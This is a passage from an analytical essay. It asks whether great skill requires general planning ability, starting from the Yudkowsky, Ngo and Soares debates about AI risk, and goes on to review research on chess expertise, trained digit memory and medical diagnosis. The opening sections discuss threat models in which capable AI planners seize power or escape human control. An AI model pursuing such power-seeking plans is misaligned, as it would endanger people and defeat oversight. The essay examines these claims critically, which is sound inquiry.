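Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 sessions, summarised Yudkowsky's view as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition." Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their predicted results. Soares imagined instructions for starting a company that succeed almost every time anyone follows them. They would have to cover how to recognise and respond to competitors, so the instructions themselves would keep directing the company toward success, whoever or whatever wrote them. A plan without this coherence defeats itself, as when someone trades five oranges for two apples, then trades the two apples for four oranges and ends up with one orange fewer.

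If the danger is in the plan, limiting an AI to giving advice helps less than one might hope. Yudkowsky said that such an AI becomes an agent once somebody adds a switch connecting its output to a motor. A commenter on the LessWrong post added that nobody can write out a complete plan for a complicated task in advance. Even in chess, a list of replies to every possible sequence of moves would be far too long, so the player has to think again after each move. A plan for years of research would also have to include something that reads the results and decides what to do next, and people would have to trust that reasoner as well as the plan. The same commenter allowed that cancer might instead be cured by a huge amount of fast trial and error.

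In a comment on the post, Ngo replied that the argument keeps the same structure if we replace "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", but we know that conclusion is false, because chess programs find winning plans without seizing power. He guessed that the argument also fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. Curing cancer and founding a billion-dollar company are somewhere in between, and he saw nothing in the argument to show whether it works for them.

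Some commenters replied that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. They said chess is safe because programmers can specify exactly which moves are available and what counts as winning. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Others said that a powerful enough AI might drug its grandmaster opponent to be sure of winning. Ngo replied that he was asking about the first AI able to do a task, not the most powerful AI that someone might assign to it.

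Ngo makes the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on claim (b). Counting plans also proves less than it seems to, because training makes a system much more likely to choose some of the plans that would work than others. A system trained on human medical research, for example, may mostly propose the kinds of things that medical researchers do.

The argument does establish a weaker claim. If a task requires steering many different parts of the world over a long period, a system that can find workable plans for it in varied circumstances already has much of what "general planning ability" means. The argument doesn't establish how many valuable tasks are like this.

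### Soares on narrow services

In July 2022 Soares applied similar reasoning to Drexler's proposal to divide AI's work among narrow services. He argued that either the services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He warned that he was responding to an imagined version of Drexler and might have misunderstood Drexler's actual views.

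Soares used "irrelevant" to mean unable to help people end the period in which someone might build a catastrophically dangerous system. A service could design better drugs than any human chemist and still be irrelevant in that sense, so his objection doesn't rule out narrow superhuman skill. He also overlooks the possibility that a collection of services could be general even if no single service is, just as an aircraft can fly although none of its parts can. Soares could fairly answer that people would then have to control the collection.

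He also expected that, even if the services worked, other developers would build undivided systems, and that these would improve so quickly that they ended the world before people with narrow services could prevent it. This objection is about competition, and it could be true even if no skill required general planning.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies to the argument in Soares and Yudkowsky's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs will end up with alien motives that become catastrophic as the systems grow more powerful. The essay argues that this concern has force but is less worrying for AIs of intermediate ability, because people don't have to give those systems long-term goals that would remain safe however hard the systems pursued them. If so, (c) could stay false for some very useful systems even where (b) is true.

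### Where the two sides part

- What is great skill made of? It could be mostly a large store of patterns combined with search, or it could depend on a few deep patterns that work on almost anything. Yudkowsky accepts that memory and search might be enough for some mathematics, so the dispute is about how much further they can go.
- Does skill carry over? Yudkowsky expects a system that is good enough at one hard task to need only small changes before it can do very different ones. Ngo expects it to lack many abilities that its training never rewarded.
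- Does planning inside a task stay there? Stockfish's does. It is less clear what happens when the task is as broad as science or engineering. Yudkowsky asked why a system able to invent molecular machines would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or that it contains the system itself.
- Which tasks need more than patterns and search? The two men agree about chess and Go, and both expect science to need more depth than mathematics. But Ngo thinks that AI could become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research while it was still far from general intelligence, and Yudkowsky doubts it.

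## Chess skill and trained memory: stored patterns and looking ahead

Psychologists were arguing about stored patterns and search decades before Ngo and Yudkowsky, and their favourite test case was the chess master. A master might win by looking further ahead than other players, or by having seen so many positions that good moves simply come to mind. If masters relied only on recognition, claim (a), that the skill uses planning inside the task, would hold for Stockfish but not for human masters.

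### De Groot's comparison

In the founding study, published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players of various strengths choose a move while thinking aloud. According to Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, de Groot found no difference between them in how far ahead they looked, how many positions they considered or how many alternatives they examined at each step. They differed in which moves they looked at. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, say that masters were very good at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones.

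Players of every strength worked out the consequences of several moves and compared them. De Groot found only that the amount of this work didn't distinguish the better players from the worse, which doesn't mean that masters hardly plan. He may also have had few weak players to compare. The weakest person in his memory experiment was about as good as a strong club player, and comparing such players can't show how much looking ahead a beginner has to learn.

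The memory experiment showed a much clearer difference between players. De Groot showed them a position from a master game they didn't know for between 2 and 15 seconds, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it on another board. His grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after seeing the board for five seconds or less, while the weakest player placed barely 50%. Reingold and colleagues (2001) report that most psychologists concluded from de Groot's work that perception and memory distinguish experts more than the ability to think ahead does.

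### Chunks

Chase and Simon repeated the memory experiment with three people: a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

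So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon explained the result with chunks, familiar groups of elements that a person stores and recognises as one unit. Short-term memory, which holds what someone has in mind at the moment, has room for only about seven items. A beginner fills it with single pieces or pairs. If a master's items are groups of four or five pieces, five items cover 20 or more.

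To check this, Chase and Simon needed a way to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. They filmed the same players copying a position from a second board that stayed in view, and assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance at that board. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds, but when the player glanced back between pieces, the gap was about three seconds. The memory task had no glances to count, so they treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks.

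The relations between pieces provided a test of whether the pauses were arbitrary dividing points. Two pieces placed in quick succession defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares, or shared a color and type far more often than two pieces picked at random. Pieces placed on either side of a pause were related about as often as chance would predict. This pattern was nearly the same in both tasks, which is good evidence that the pauses marked real divisions.

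Of the master's 77 chunks in 14 positions, 60 were ordinary patterns: chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of one color. Stronger players also recalled larger chunks, at least at the start of each attempt. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, the club player's 2.6 and the beginner's 2.4. The master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks and the others fewer than six, contrary to the prediction that everyone would recall about the same number.

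With only one master in the study, that result was hard to interpret. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer screen in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), they found the same two-second boundary but much larger chunks, up to 17 pieces on average for masters and grandmasters. Players in the original experiment had picked up real pieces and could hold only so many in one hand, which had split large chunks into smaller ones.

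Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that learned chunks, then tested it on the five-second task. It did better than strong club players but worse than masters. Extrapolating from its results, they estimated that a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Simon and Chase compared this with the number of words a competent English speaker knows, and thought that learning that many chunks would take at least ten years.

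### Random positions again

Chess masters keep a small advantage in recalling random positions, although textbooks have reported that they lose it entirely. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random positions, mostly as a control. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's own study. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand tries. Single experiments had missed the effect because it is small and they had tested few people. An extra 400 Elo points corresponded to recalling about one more piece from random positions and about five more from real ones.

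Masters' small advantage in remembering random positions supports the chunk theory. Scattering the pieces destroys any plan or theme, but a few familiar groups will still appear by chance, and someone who knows tens of thousands of groups will notice more of them. A theory in which masters remember only the overall meaning of a position does not easily explain the advantage, because a random position has none.

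Experts outside chess also tend to recall random material from their own field better than less skilled people do. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 groups of participants from games, music, programming, sport and other fields. Programmers, for instance, had to recall shuffled lines of code. Expertise and recall of random material correlated at 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that researchers probably never published.

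### Templates

The chunk theory had a more serious problem explaining how well players remembered the board after the five seconds were up. The theory assumed that storing a new chunk permanently takes about eight seconds, so a player who has seen a board for five seconds must be holding it in short-term memory, and anything else that fills short-term memory should erase it. In 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board, and kept some of them busy with another task. Their performance fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position reduced their recall only slightly.

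Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players up to five boards in a row, for five seconds each, before asking them to recall any. Strong players recalled more pieces than the original theory predicted. One master trained until he could reproduce nine boards with better than 70% accuracy, placing up to 160 pieces correctly.

Gobet and Simon concluded that when players meet the same kind of position often enough, the chunk for it grows into a template. A template has a large chunk as its fixed core and slots for the details that vary from game to game. Filling a slot takes about a second, much less time than learning a new chunk. The player can remember a whole board as one template with a few details filled in.

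Chassy and colleagues, in the *Journal of Expertise*, give the isolated pawn as an example. Suppose White has a pawn on d4, in the middle of the board, and no pawns on the files to either side. No other white pawn can defend it or chase away a black knight on d5, directly in front of it. Players reach this structure from several openings, and both sides can tell from it roughly what to do. Black wants to block the pawn and then attack it, while White wants to use the open lines around it. The pawns would form the core of the template. One slot might hold the position of White's bishop, on d3 or b3, and others might hold typical moves and plans.

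Templates therefore connect what a player sees with what the player might do next. Some researchers still doubt that familiar patterns explain all of the memory advantage. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that strategic knowledge also helps and can link two positions that share no visible pattern. Since templates already contain plans, the disagreement may be mainly about how experts access their strategic knowledge.

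### A student who learned to recall 80 digits

Studies of chess masters leave open whether the masters had unusual memories to begin with. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, avoided this problem by starting with a student, SF, who had an average memory and average intelligence for a college student. For about an hour a day, two to five days a week, an experimenter read him random digits at one per second and he tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

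SF began with a span of about seven digits, like most people. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped, and he reported a new method. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups can't be times, so around the 60th session he added ages. He remembered 896 as 89.6 years old, a "very old man". After more than 250 hours of practice over two years, his span was about 80 digits, four times the highest anyone had previously recorded.

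Chase and Ericsson tested whether the codes were responsible. Before SF started using ages, they gave him lists with no running times in them, and his span fell from about 16 to 12.7. A few days later they gave him lists made entirely of running times, and it rose from 15.3 to 19.5. To find out where he was keeping the digits, they had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before answering. He lost almost nothing except the last group, because the rest was already in long-term memory. His short-term memory apparently hadn't grown, since he never coded more than five digits as one unit. He had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order, so he learned to arrange them in clusters, and the clusters in larger clusters.

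After a runner had practiced memorizing digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him on consonants. He could repeat about six, no better than anyone else, because he had memorized digits as running times and couldn't do the same with letters.

SF's digit recall is about as clear a case of narrow competence as we have in humans. We can learn little about planning from the recall itself, because it needs hardly any. The case is more useful for judging claim (d), that acquiring a skill takes general planning even if using it doesn't. SF had to notice that he was stuck, think of something he already knew that could help, and extend the method when it broke down. When Chase and Ericsson gave him lists with no running times in his usual grouping, he found two ways around the problem within the session. He turned 564 into a mile time of 6:04 and remembered that he had converted it, and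 he split 13 digits as 1-3-3-3-3 instead of his usual 3-3-3-4, which brought some running times back. Another student, who never thought of a code and quit after a couple of weeks, barely improved. SF's narrow skill did seem to come from flexible thinking about how to improve, though two people can't establish a general rule.

### Do stronger players look further ahead?

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that chess players mainly look ahead, and that Chase and Simon had neglected this in their work on recall. In his theory, masters are better because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions better, and know more. He and Robert Reynolds found evidence for this in 1982, when they showed semi-random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. The stronger players were no better at recalling the positions, but they were better at searching them for a good move.

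In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) replied that Holding had misread the chunk theory. Chase and Simon had never denied that masters search. In their account, a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind. The player imagines the move and sees new patterns in the resulting position, which suggest further moves. A memory test on the position where the search begins therefore misses most of the patterns a player uses. Even if that position is unfamiliar, a few imagined moves may lead to a familiar one.

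A middle-game position often allows about 30 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, would mean following 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, lines of play, which no human can do. If recognizing patterns narrows the choice to three moves each time, only 81 lines remain. A master with good patterns and a beginner with poor ones could then examine the same number of lines, as de Groot found, and the master would still choose far better moves.

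Holding also objected that most of Chase and Simon's chunks consisted of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that a player can infer from the pawns where the other pieces belong, as with the knight in front of the isolated pawn. They conceded more on chunk size and on how quickly players store positions. Holding had been right about both, and the template theory had since revised the account.

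Later studies found that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but not wider. Gobet and Simon suggest that strong players can search deeply but usually don't need to. Templates may also make search easier. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), Gobet proposes that they let a player store information quickly during search, think in terms of types of position as well as single moves, and restore parts of the imagined board that have begun to fade.

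Speed chess shows that masters can play well with little search, but not that they can play well by recognition alone. A player who has five minutes for a 40-move game gets an average of 7.5 seconds per move, and masters still play well. Gobet and Simon cite a 1988 study of move quality under time pressure by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, and a study of their own on grandmaster play, as evidence that a master's first impression is good enough for a reasonable speed game or for playing many weaker opponents at once. They say that professional chess also takes search and careful evaluation. Holding thought instead that masters playing fast quickly identify a goal and search selectively around it, though he didn't say how they identify it. Both explanations are consistent with masters' speed play, because a master can look some way ahead in 7.5 seconds.

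### Measuring planning in four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that researchers have had trouble predicting individual players' moves, which makes it hard to estimate how far ahead a player looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to plan.

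The researchers built a model of how people choose moves. It first gives a position a quick score, based on how close the pieces are to the centre and on patterns such as three in a row with the fourth square empty. Then it looks ahead. Suppose Black has two possible moves, with quick scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model first examines White's replies to the higher-scoring move. If one reply would lower the score to 0.3, Black's move is now worth 0.3, and the model turns to the other move. It drops moves that look much worse than the best available. It also misses some patterns at random on every turn, as a distracted person would.

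Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each player's choices. They took the player's planning depth to be how far ahead the fitted model searched along the best line it had found. In games among 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41% of moves that were not used to fit it. It also partly predicted how long people took to move and which squares they looked at. Versions without look-ahead could not adequately explain people's choices. These results are good evidence for claim (a) in this game, and they don't depend on what players say about their own thinking.

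Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. The players gained 90 Elo points on average. By the Elo formula, someone who gained that much would score about 63% against their earlier self. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' evaluation got slightly worse, meaning their quick scores matched the true value of positions less well, and this lowered their ratings by about 7 points. These effects add up to 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained, and each estimate has a sizeable margin of error.

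Planning depth rose by about one move over the five sessions. The players also played faster in the later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the increase.

People may learn differently in a laboratory than at home, so the researchers also obtained data from a mobile app that offered the game. They randomly picked 1,000 users who had played at least 100 games and compared successive blocks of 20 games. Playing strength again rose by roughly 90 points between the first block and the last. Users planned more deeply and had fewer lapses. In this group evaluation also improved, probably because the app users started with poorer evaluation than the laboratory players and had more to learn.

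The time-limit experiment is harder to interpret. Another 30 people played games with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned about half a move deeper, as the researchers had predicted, but they didn't play any better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. This is odd, since one would expect an unhurried player to miss less. Perhaps attention wanders during a longer search, or perhaps the model overestimates how much people planned.

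There are other reasons not to take the depth figures literally. The model's estimate is that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report and more than earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people stop sooner. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell but planning still became deeper with practice, so the increase is more trustworthy than the number of moves.

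Their players were also experts only compared with beginners. They played for about three and a half hours over the five sessions, while a chess master has played for ten years or more. This difference in experience may explain why planning depth mattered more in their study than in de Groot's. People may first learn to look further ahead and later improve mainly by learning more patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues suspect that knowing particular patterns matters more in chess and Go, where many important features are far from obvious.

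### Why patterns and planning go together

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, discusses whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead search. The four-in-a-row results are evidence that search improves with skill, but they don't count against pattern recognition, because van Opheusden and colleagues also found that experienced players had better memory for positions. In an experiment like de Groot's, they showed 19 people from the learning study and 19 newcomers a series of positions for ten seconds each. The experienced players were better at rebuilding the features that the model uses to evaluate a position. The researchers think that a player who sees these features more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

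That agrees well with Gobet and Simon's account of chess, in which players use patterns to decide which moves deserve attention and to evaluate imagined positions, and rely on planning for the rest. Both groups of researchers accept that skilled players plan, so (a) is true for human board games, though players may choose easy moves mostly by recognition.

The evidence on (b), that the skill uses planning which works in any domain, is less direct. Experts' gains from practice look narrow. Gobet and Simon's 1996 review describes a 1927 study in which Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik gave top masters a series of psychological tests. The masters did better than other people only on tests that involved chess material. If four-in-a-row players plan deeper because they have learned to see rows of three, that won't help them plan something unrelated, such as moving to another city.

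But the same players were already looking several moves ahead in their first session, when the game was new to them, so they must have had that ability beforehand. It could be a general ability to plan, to which practice adds patterns for one game, or a skill carried over from similar games such as noughts and crosses. None of these experiments tested the players' planning or examined their goals outside the game, so they provide no evidence about (c).

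## Is there a general skill of medical diagnosis?

Medical diagnosis can show whether someone who reasons well about one kind of problem also reasons well about others. Chess can't, because a chess player faces the same game every time. A doctor may see a patient with a failing kidney in the morning and a child with a heart murmur in the afternoon. If diagnosis depends mainly on a general reasoning skill, a doctor who does well with the first patient should usually do well with the second. That would support a limited version of claim (b), in which one ability serves many fields of medicine.

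### Early guesses

Research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada looked for a general skill of medical diagnosis around 1970. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980) recall that the McMaster work began when Barrows was designing "problem boxes" for neurology students and needed to know how practising doctors handled patients' problems. Simulated patients, people trained to act out an illness, let researchers give every doctor the same case.

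*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews what research groups at Michigan State and McMaster found. The Michigan State researchers asked doctors and students to think aloud as they dealt with a patient. The McMaster researchers filmed the meeting, played it back, and asked what the doctor had been thinking. Both groups found that the doctor thought of several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then gathered information to support them or rule them out. They called this hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

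Experts thought of better diagnoses than students did, but not more of them, and not sooner. The accuracy of these early guesses strongly predicted whether the final diagnosis was right. De Groot had found much the same in chess, where stronger players examined better moves but not more of them.

Expert doctors use a general method of comparing possible explanations, as does a mechanic tracing a rattle in a car. Beginners use the same method, so it can't explain why experts are better. It also isn't quite planning, because planning compares actions. It becomes planning when the doctor chooses the next question or test by working out which answer would distinguish between two diseases.

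### How little one case predicts another

The other result was stronger evidence against a general skill. Success on one case only weakly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Elstein, of the Michigan State group, called this content specificity. Many researchers now call it case specificity, a term that does not imply a cause.

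Suppose half the doctors in a group diagnose patient A correctly and half diagnose patient B correctly. If the correlation between their results on the two patients is 0.1, a doctor who was right about A has a 55% chance of being right about B, and a doctor who was wrong about A has a 45% chance. With a correlation of 0.3, the chances are 65% and 35%. Without the results on A, the estimate would be 50% for every doctor, so even at the top of the range, knowing how a doctor did on A only modestly improves a prediction about B.

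### What experts have instead

Researchers then turned from how doctors reason to what they know. One idea was the illness script, a story-like account of a typical case of a disease. It covers the sort of person who gets the disease, what goes wrong in the body, and what the doctor sees as a result. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt found that people who had seen more patients with a disease mentioned more of its enabling conditions, which are background facts such as age or habits that make the disease more likely.

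A second idea, knowledge encapsulation, explains why experts mention less biology than people with less training when they explain a case. Henk Schmidt and colleagues proposed that experts have condensed the biology into a few clinical concepts. A student may trace a patient's low blood pressure back through leaking blood vessels and inflammation to bacteria in the blood, while an experienced doctor thinks "sepsis" and can fill in the rest if necessary. Norman compares this to knowing 14 × 14 by heart and no longer needing the rules of multiplication.

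The results of *Biomedical knowledge* (Rikers, Schmidt and Moulaert, 2005) fit encapsulation better than the idea that experts store their biology separately and rarely use it. The researchers gave medical students and family doctors a case to read, then showed them terms and asked whether each was related to it. The doctors judged related biological terms faster than unrelated ones, and outperformed the students on related biological and diagnostic terms. Reading the case seems to have made the relevant biology easier to access, even though nobody had asked for an explanation.

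Doctors also remember particular patients. In an experiment by Norman and two colleagues, doctors in specialist training learned to read heart tracings from a set of examples. For half of them, the example of one kind of heart attack came from a 55-year-old banker, and for the other half, from an 80-year-old woman. Later they all saw an ambiguous tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a different problem, a fault in the heart's electrical system. Accuracy was 23% when the patient's details matched the earlier heart attack example and 46% when they didn't. Being a banker has no bearing on the diagnosis, so no sensible rule would have used it. The doctors were apparently reminded of the earlier patient without noticing.

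Teaching students a general method of diagnosis mostly hasn't helped much, which is evidence against such a method being the key to diagnosis. One training programme got students to describe symptoms in the terms that experts use, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as other students'. In dermatology, students told to go by overall resemblance did as well as students told to identify each feature first. A later group, told to start from resemblance and then check systematically, did about 10% better, so strategy can help. But Elstein himself came to think that accuracy depends more on mastery of the content than on strategy (Elstein and Schwartz, 2002, *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*).

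### A boy with a heart murmur

In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues recorded four medical students who had just finished a six-week course on children's hearts, four trainees, and four experts reasoning about the same patients. Two of the experts had practised for more than 20 years. Each participant read real hospital records aloud, one finding at a time, and said what came to mind.

The first patient was a boy with a narrowing in the path that blood takes from the heart to the body. Usually the narrow part is the aortic valve itself. Less often it lies just above the valve or, as in this boy, just below it. The important findings came in this order:

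- The boy's face looked normal, which counts against a narrowing above the valve.
- A doctor could feel a vibration, or thrill, through his chest. This suggests a narrowed valve, though all three conditions can produce it.
- There was no click as the valve opened. A narrowed valve usually clicks, so this was the strongest evidence against it.
- There was a murmur, which again suggests the valve without excluding the others.
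- An x-ray showed a prominent aorta, the large artery beyond the valve. This also counts against a narrowing above the valve.

One student favoured a problem with the valve, so he expected the aorta to have widened. The absence of a click bothered him because he took it to mean that the aorta probably hadn't widened. When he read that the aorta was prominent, he was satisfied, and suggested that whoever examined the boy might have missed a click.

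Feltovich and colleagues trace his mistake to one wrong belief. He seems to have thought that a tight valve widens the aorta, and that the widened aorta then makes the click. If that were true, an x-ray of the aorta would be better evidence than the click and could replace it. In fact the tight valve causes the click directly, so the absence of a click is evidence against a tight valve, however wide the aorta is. The students' introductory textbook had stated or strongly implied the same wrong belief.

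Both veterans got the right answer. One named all three sites as soon as he read about the thrill. He said the missing click made the valve less likely, though a very severely narrowed valve might not click, and he began to think more seriously about a narrowing below the valve. The other first assumed the problem had to be the valve, then dropped that idea on reading about the missing click and turned to the other two sites.

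The student formed a hypothesis, saw that a prediction had failed, and looked for an explanation, so it is hard to say that he reasoned worse than the specialists. They had more accurate expectations and a ready list of alternatives. All four students chose the valve, as did two trainees and the two less experienced experts. Six of these eight never considered the right disease. All six could describe it in interviews afterwards, but nothing in the record had brought it to mind. Feltovich and colleagues think that the veterans store the three conditions together, so thinking of one reminds them of the others.

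The other cases show how uneven skill can be within one small specialty. The trainee who missed both this case and the next was the only trainee to get the fourth one right. One of the veterans was right about the first three patients but wrong about the fourth.

### Remembering patients

After a brief look, chess experts remember far more of a position than beginners do. Norman reports that many more studies failed to find a similar advantage in medical experts' memory for cases than found one. Sometimes people midway through their training recall more than either beginners or experts. A doctor gains little from remembering every normal blood result, whereas a chess player has to keep track of every piece. And if medical experts store a summary in place of the details, they will have fewer details to repeat.

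Kidney medicine is a partial exception, perhaps because diagnosis can depend on combining many laboratory values. The doctoral thesis *Developing Clinical Competence* (Wimmers, 2006) describes an experiment with kidney specialists and two groups of students. When participants had to comment on each laboratory value, recall rose steadily with expertise. The specialists could evidently take in the details, but everyday diagnosis didn't require them to.

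### Hard cases and other people's specialties

Specialists don't always rely on recognition. Norman describes a study of very difficult kidney cases in which kidney specialists used far more basic science in their explanations than novices did, and were much more successful. The specialists seem to have reasoned explicitly through biology that they normally leave implicit.

The study is good evidence that expertise is more than a store of familiar cases, though it doesn't prove that causal reasoning produced the specialists' success, because they also knew more about everything. It's weaker evidence for a general skill, since predicting what a damaged kidney will do with salt and water requires knowing a great deal about kidneys. In *Is analytic information processing a feature of expertise in medicine?*, McLaughlin, Rikers and Schmidt (2008) warn against any general rule about how experts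 reason. Step-by-step analysis appears to distinguish experts on some problems, depending on their difficulty and the field.

Norman points out that we don't know how an expert recognises that a case doesn't fit the usual pattern and changes approach. This ability might be a general skill, or it might be one more thing that experts learn about their own field, just as the veterans knew what a missing click meant.

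Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues (2002), in *The robustness of medical expertise*, gave heart specialists and lung specialists two heart cases and two lung cases. Both groups were faster and more accurate in their own specialty. But how much they recalled of the cases and how they explained the symptoms didn't differ significantly between the two fields, although specialists outside their own field might be expected to fall back on first principles, as they would with a hard case. Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, presented heart cases in four parts, from the patient's history to the laboratory results and additional findings. Heart specialists again differed from lung specialists and students mainly in speed and accuracy, although the researchers had expected them to concentrate on different parts of the case.

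I think the more likely explanation is that lung specialists also have scripts for heart disease, only fewer and rougher ones. The two fields are closely related, and both groups had the same general medical training. The result could instead reflect a general way of reasoning that specialists take into other fields. Giving heart specialists cases from a field as remote as psychiatry would be a stronger test of that.

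### Evidence for a general ability

The best evidence on the other side also comes from Wimmers's thesis. Wimmers and colleagues compared three statistical models of medical students' final scores in ten clinical disciplines. In the first, one general ability explained all the scores. In the second, the scores were independent, as they would be if each depended only on knowledge of its own discipline. Neither fitted well enough. The third model, which combined a general ability with knowledge specific to each discipline, fitted best.

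To check whether the general factor was just what students had learned before they began clinical work, the researchers added a measure of that knowledge. In the model that fitted best, this knowledge affected the ten scores directly and separately from the general factor. Its correlations with the scores were modest, averaging 0.19. Wimmers concludes that clinical competence combines specific knowledge with a general problem-solving ability.

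The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and so is the existence of a general factor, but the scores don't show that the factor is problem-solving ability. A student who works hard, speaks confidently to examiners and learned a lot from good supervisors would also tend to do well in all ten disciplines. To identify the factor as problem solving, researchers would need to measure problem-solving ability separately, with unfamiliar problems that require no medical knowledge, and show that it predicts the clinical scores.

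In another experiment in the thesis, students, trainee paediatricians and senior paediatricians worked through five computer-based cases and chose which information to look at. According to the thesis's *Summary and Conclusions*, they were consistent from case to case in how they gathered information, especially when taking the patient's history and choosing what to examine. They were much less consistent in whether they reached the right diagnosis. So doctors may have general habits for gathering information, even though getting the diagnosis right depends on what they know about the disease.

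### Could the low correlations be noise?

Any test measures with some error, and error lowers correlations. If two cases are equally reliable, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between the same doctors' scores on two equivalent tests of the same case. If it were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between two cases would be measured as 0.2, which is in the middle of the range that Elstein and others found.

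Kreiter, in *Case Specificity*, suspects that psychologists have built theories of clinical reasoning on measurement error, because measures of clinical skill are much less exact than physical measures such as thumb length. There is some evidence for this. Rencic (2020), in *Clinical reasoning performance assessment*, cites studies in which doctors' performance correlated poorly between occasions even when the findings and the diagnosis were the same. A difference in knowledge is not the obvious explanation for that inconsistency.

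Norman, Bordage and colleagues studied a written test that asked several questions about each patient. They found that about 80% of the error variance came from differences among questions about the same patient, and relatively little from differences between patients. This suggests that knowledge of particular diseases doesn't fully explain performance, since a doctor should then do consistently well or badly on all the questions about one patient. Some of the variation within patients could come from very fine-grained knowledge, such as knowing the right test for a disease but not the right dose, and some is probably chance.

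Low correlations between single cases are also compatible with large overall differences between doctors. If any two cases correlate at 0.2, the standard formula for longer tests predicts that doctors' average scores on ten cases will correlate with their averages on another ten at

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71

Some doctors can therefore be reliably better than others, even though it is hard to identify them from one case. We can't tell from the formula why they are better, because wide medical knowledge would produce the same number as a general reasoning skill.

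These correlations are also limited in what they can show about general ability, because everyone in the studies had got into medical school and the participants were probably more alike in general reasoning than people at large. An ability they all have to about the same degree can't explain the differences between them, but they may all still need it. The research gives good reason to think that knowledge separates expert diagnosticians from students, but leaves open whether someone with the knowledge and no general ability to reason could diagnose at all.

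### Treatment is another matter

Nearly all of this work is about diagnosis, and Norman says mostly in internal medicine. Some of the studies also removed planning from the task. Feltovich and colleagues fixed the order of the findings so that everyone would respond to the same information, which meant that participants could not decide what to ask or which test to order.

Treatment depends much more on planning than diagnosis does. A doctor treating an old man with a weak heart and poor kidneys may have to choose between a drug that will ease his breathing this week but strain his kidneys and a gentler one that may not work in time. The doctor also has to consider what to do if the first choice fails, and whether the patient will take the tablets at home. Norman writes that we know little about how doctors weigh such medical, social and psychological factors. Decision analysis uses the probabilities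 and values of outcomes to calculate what doctors should do. Norman suspects that doctors may use their knowledge of causes extensively in managing patients, and in fields such as anaesthesia and intensive care, but in 2005 researchers had yet to examine this.

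## Do skills carry over to other fields?

Heart specialists are slower and less accurate on lung cases, and psychologists have studied this kind of loss for more than a century. The early work was partly a response to schools' claims that their exercises improved pupils' general attention and accuracy. If skills in general carried over this way, anyone who became very good at one thing would also get better at many others, so great skill would rarely stay narrow.

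### Shared elements

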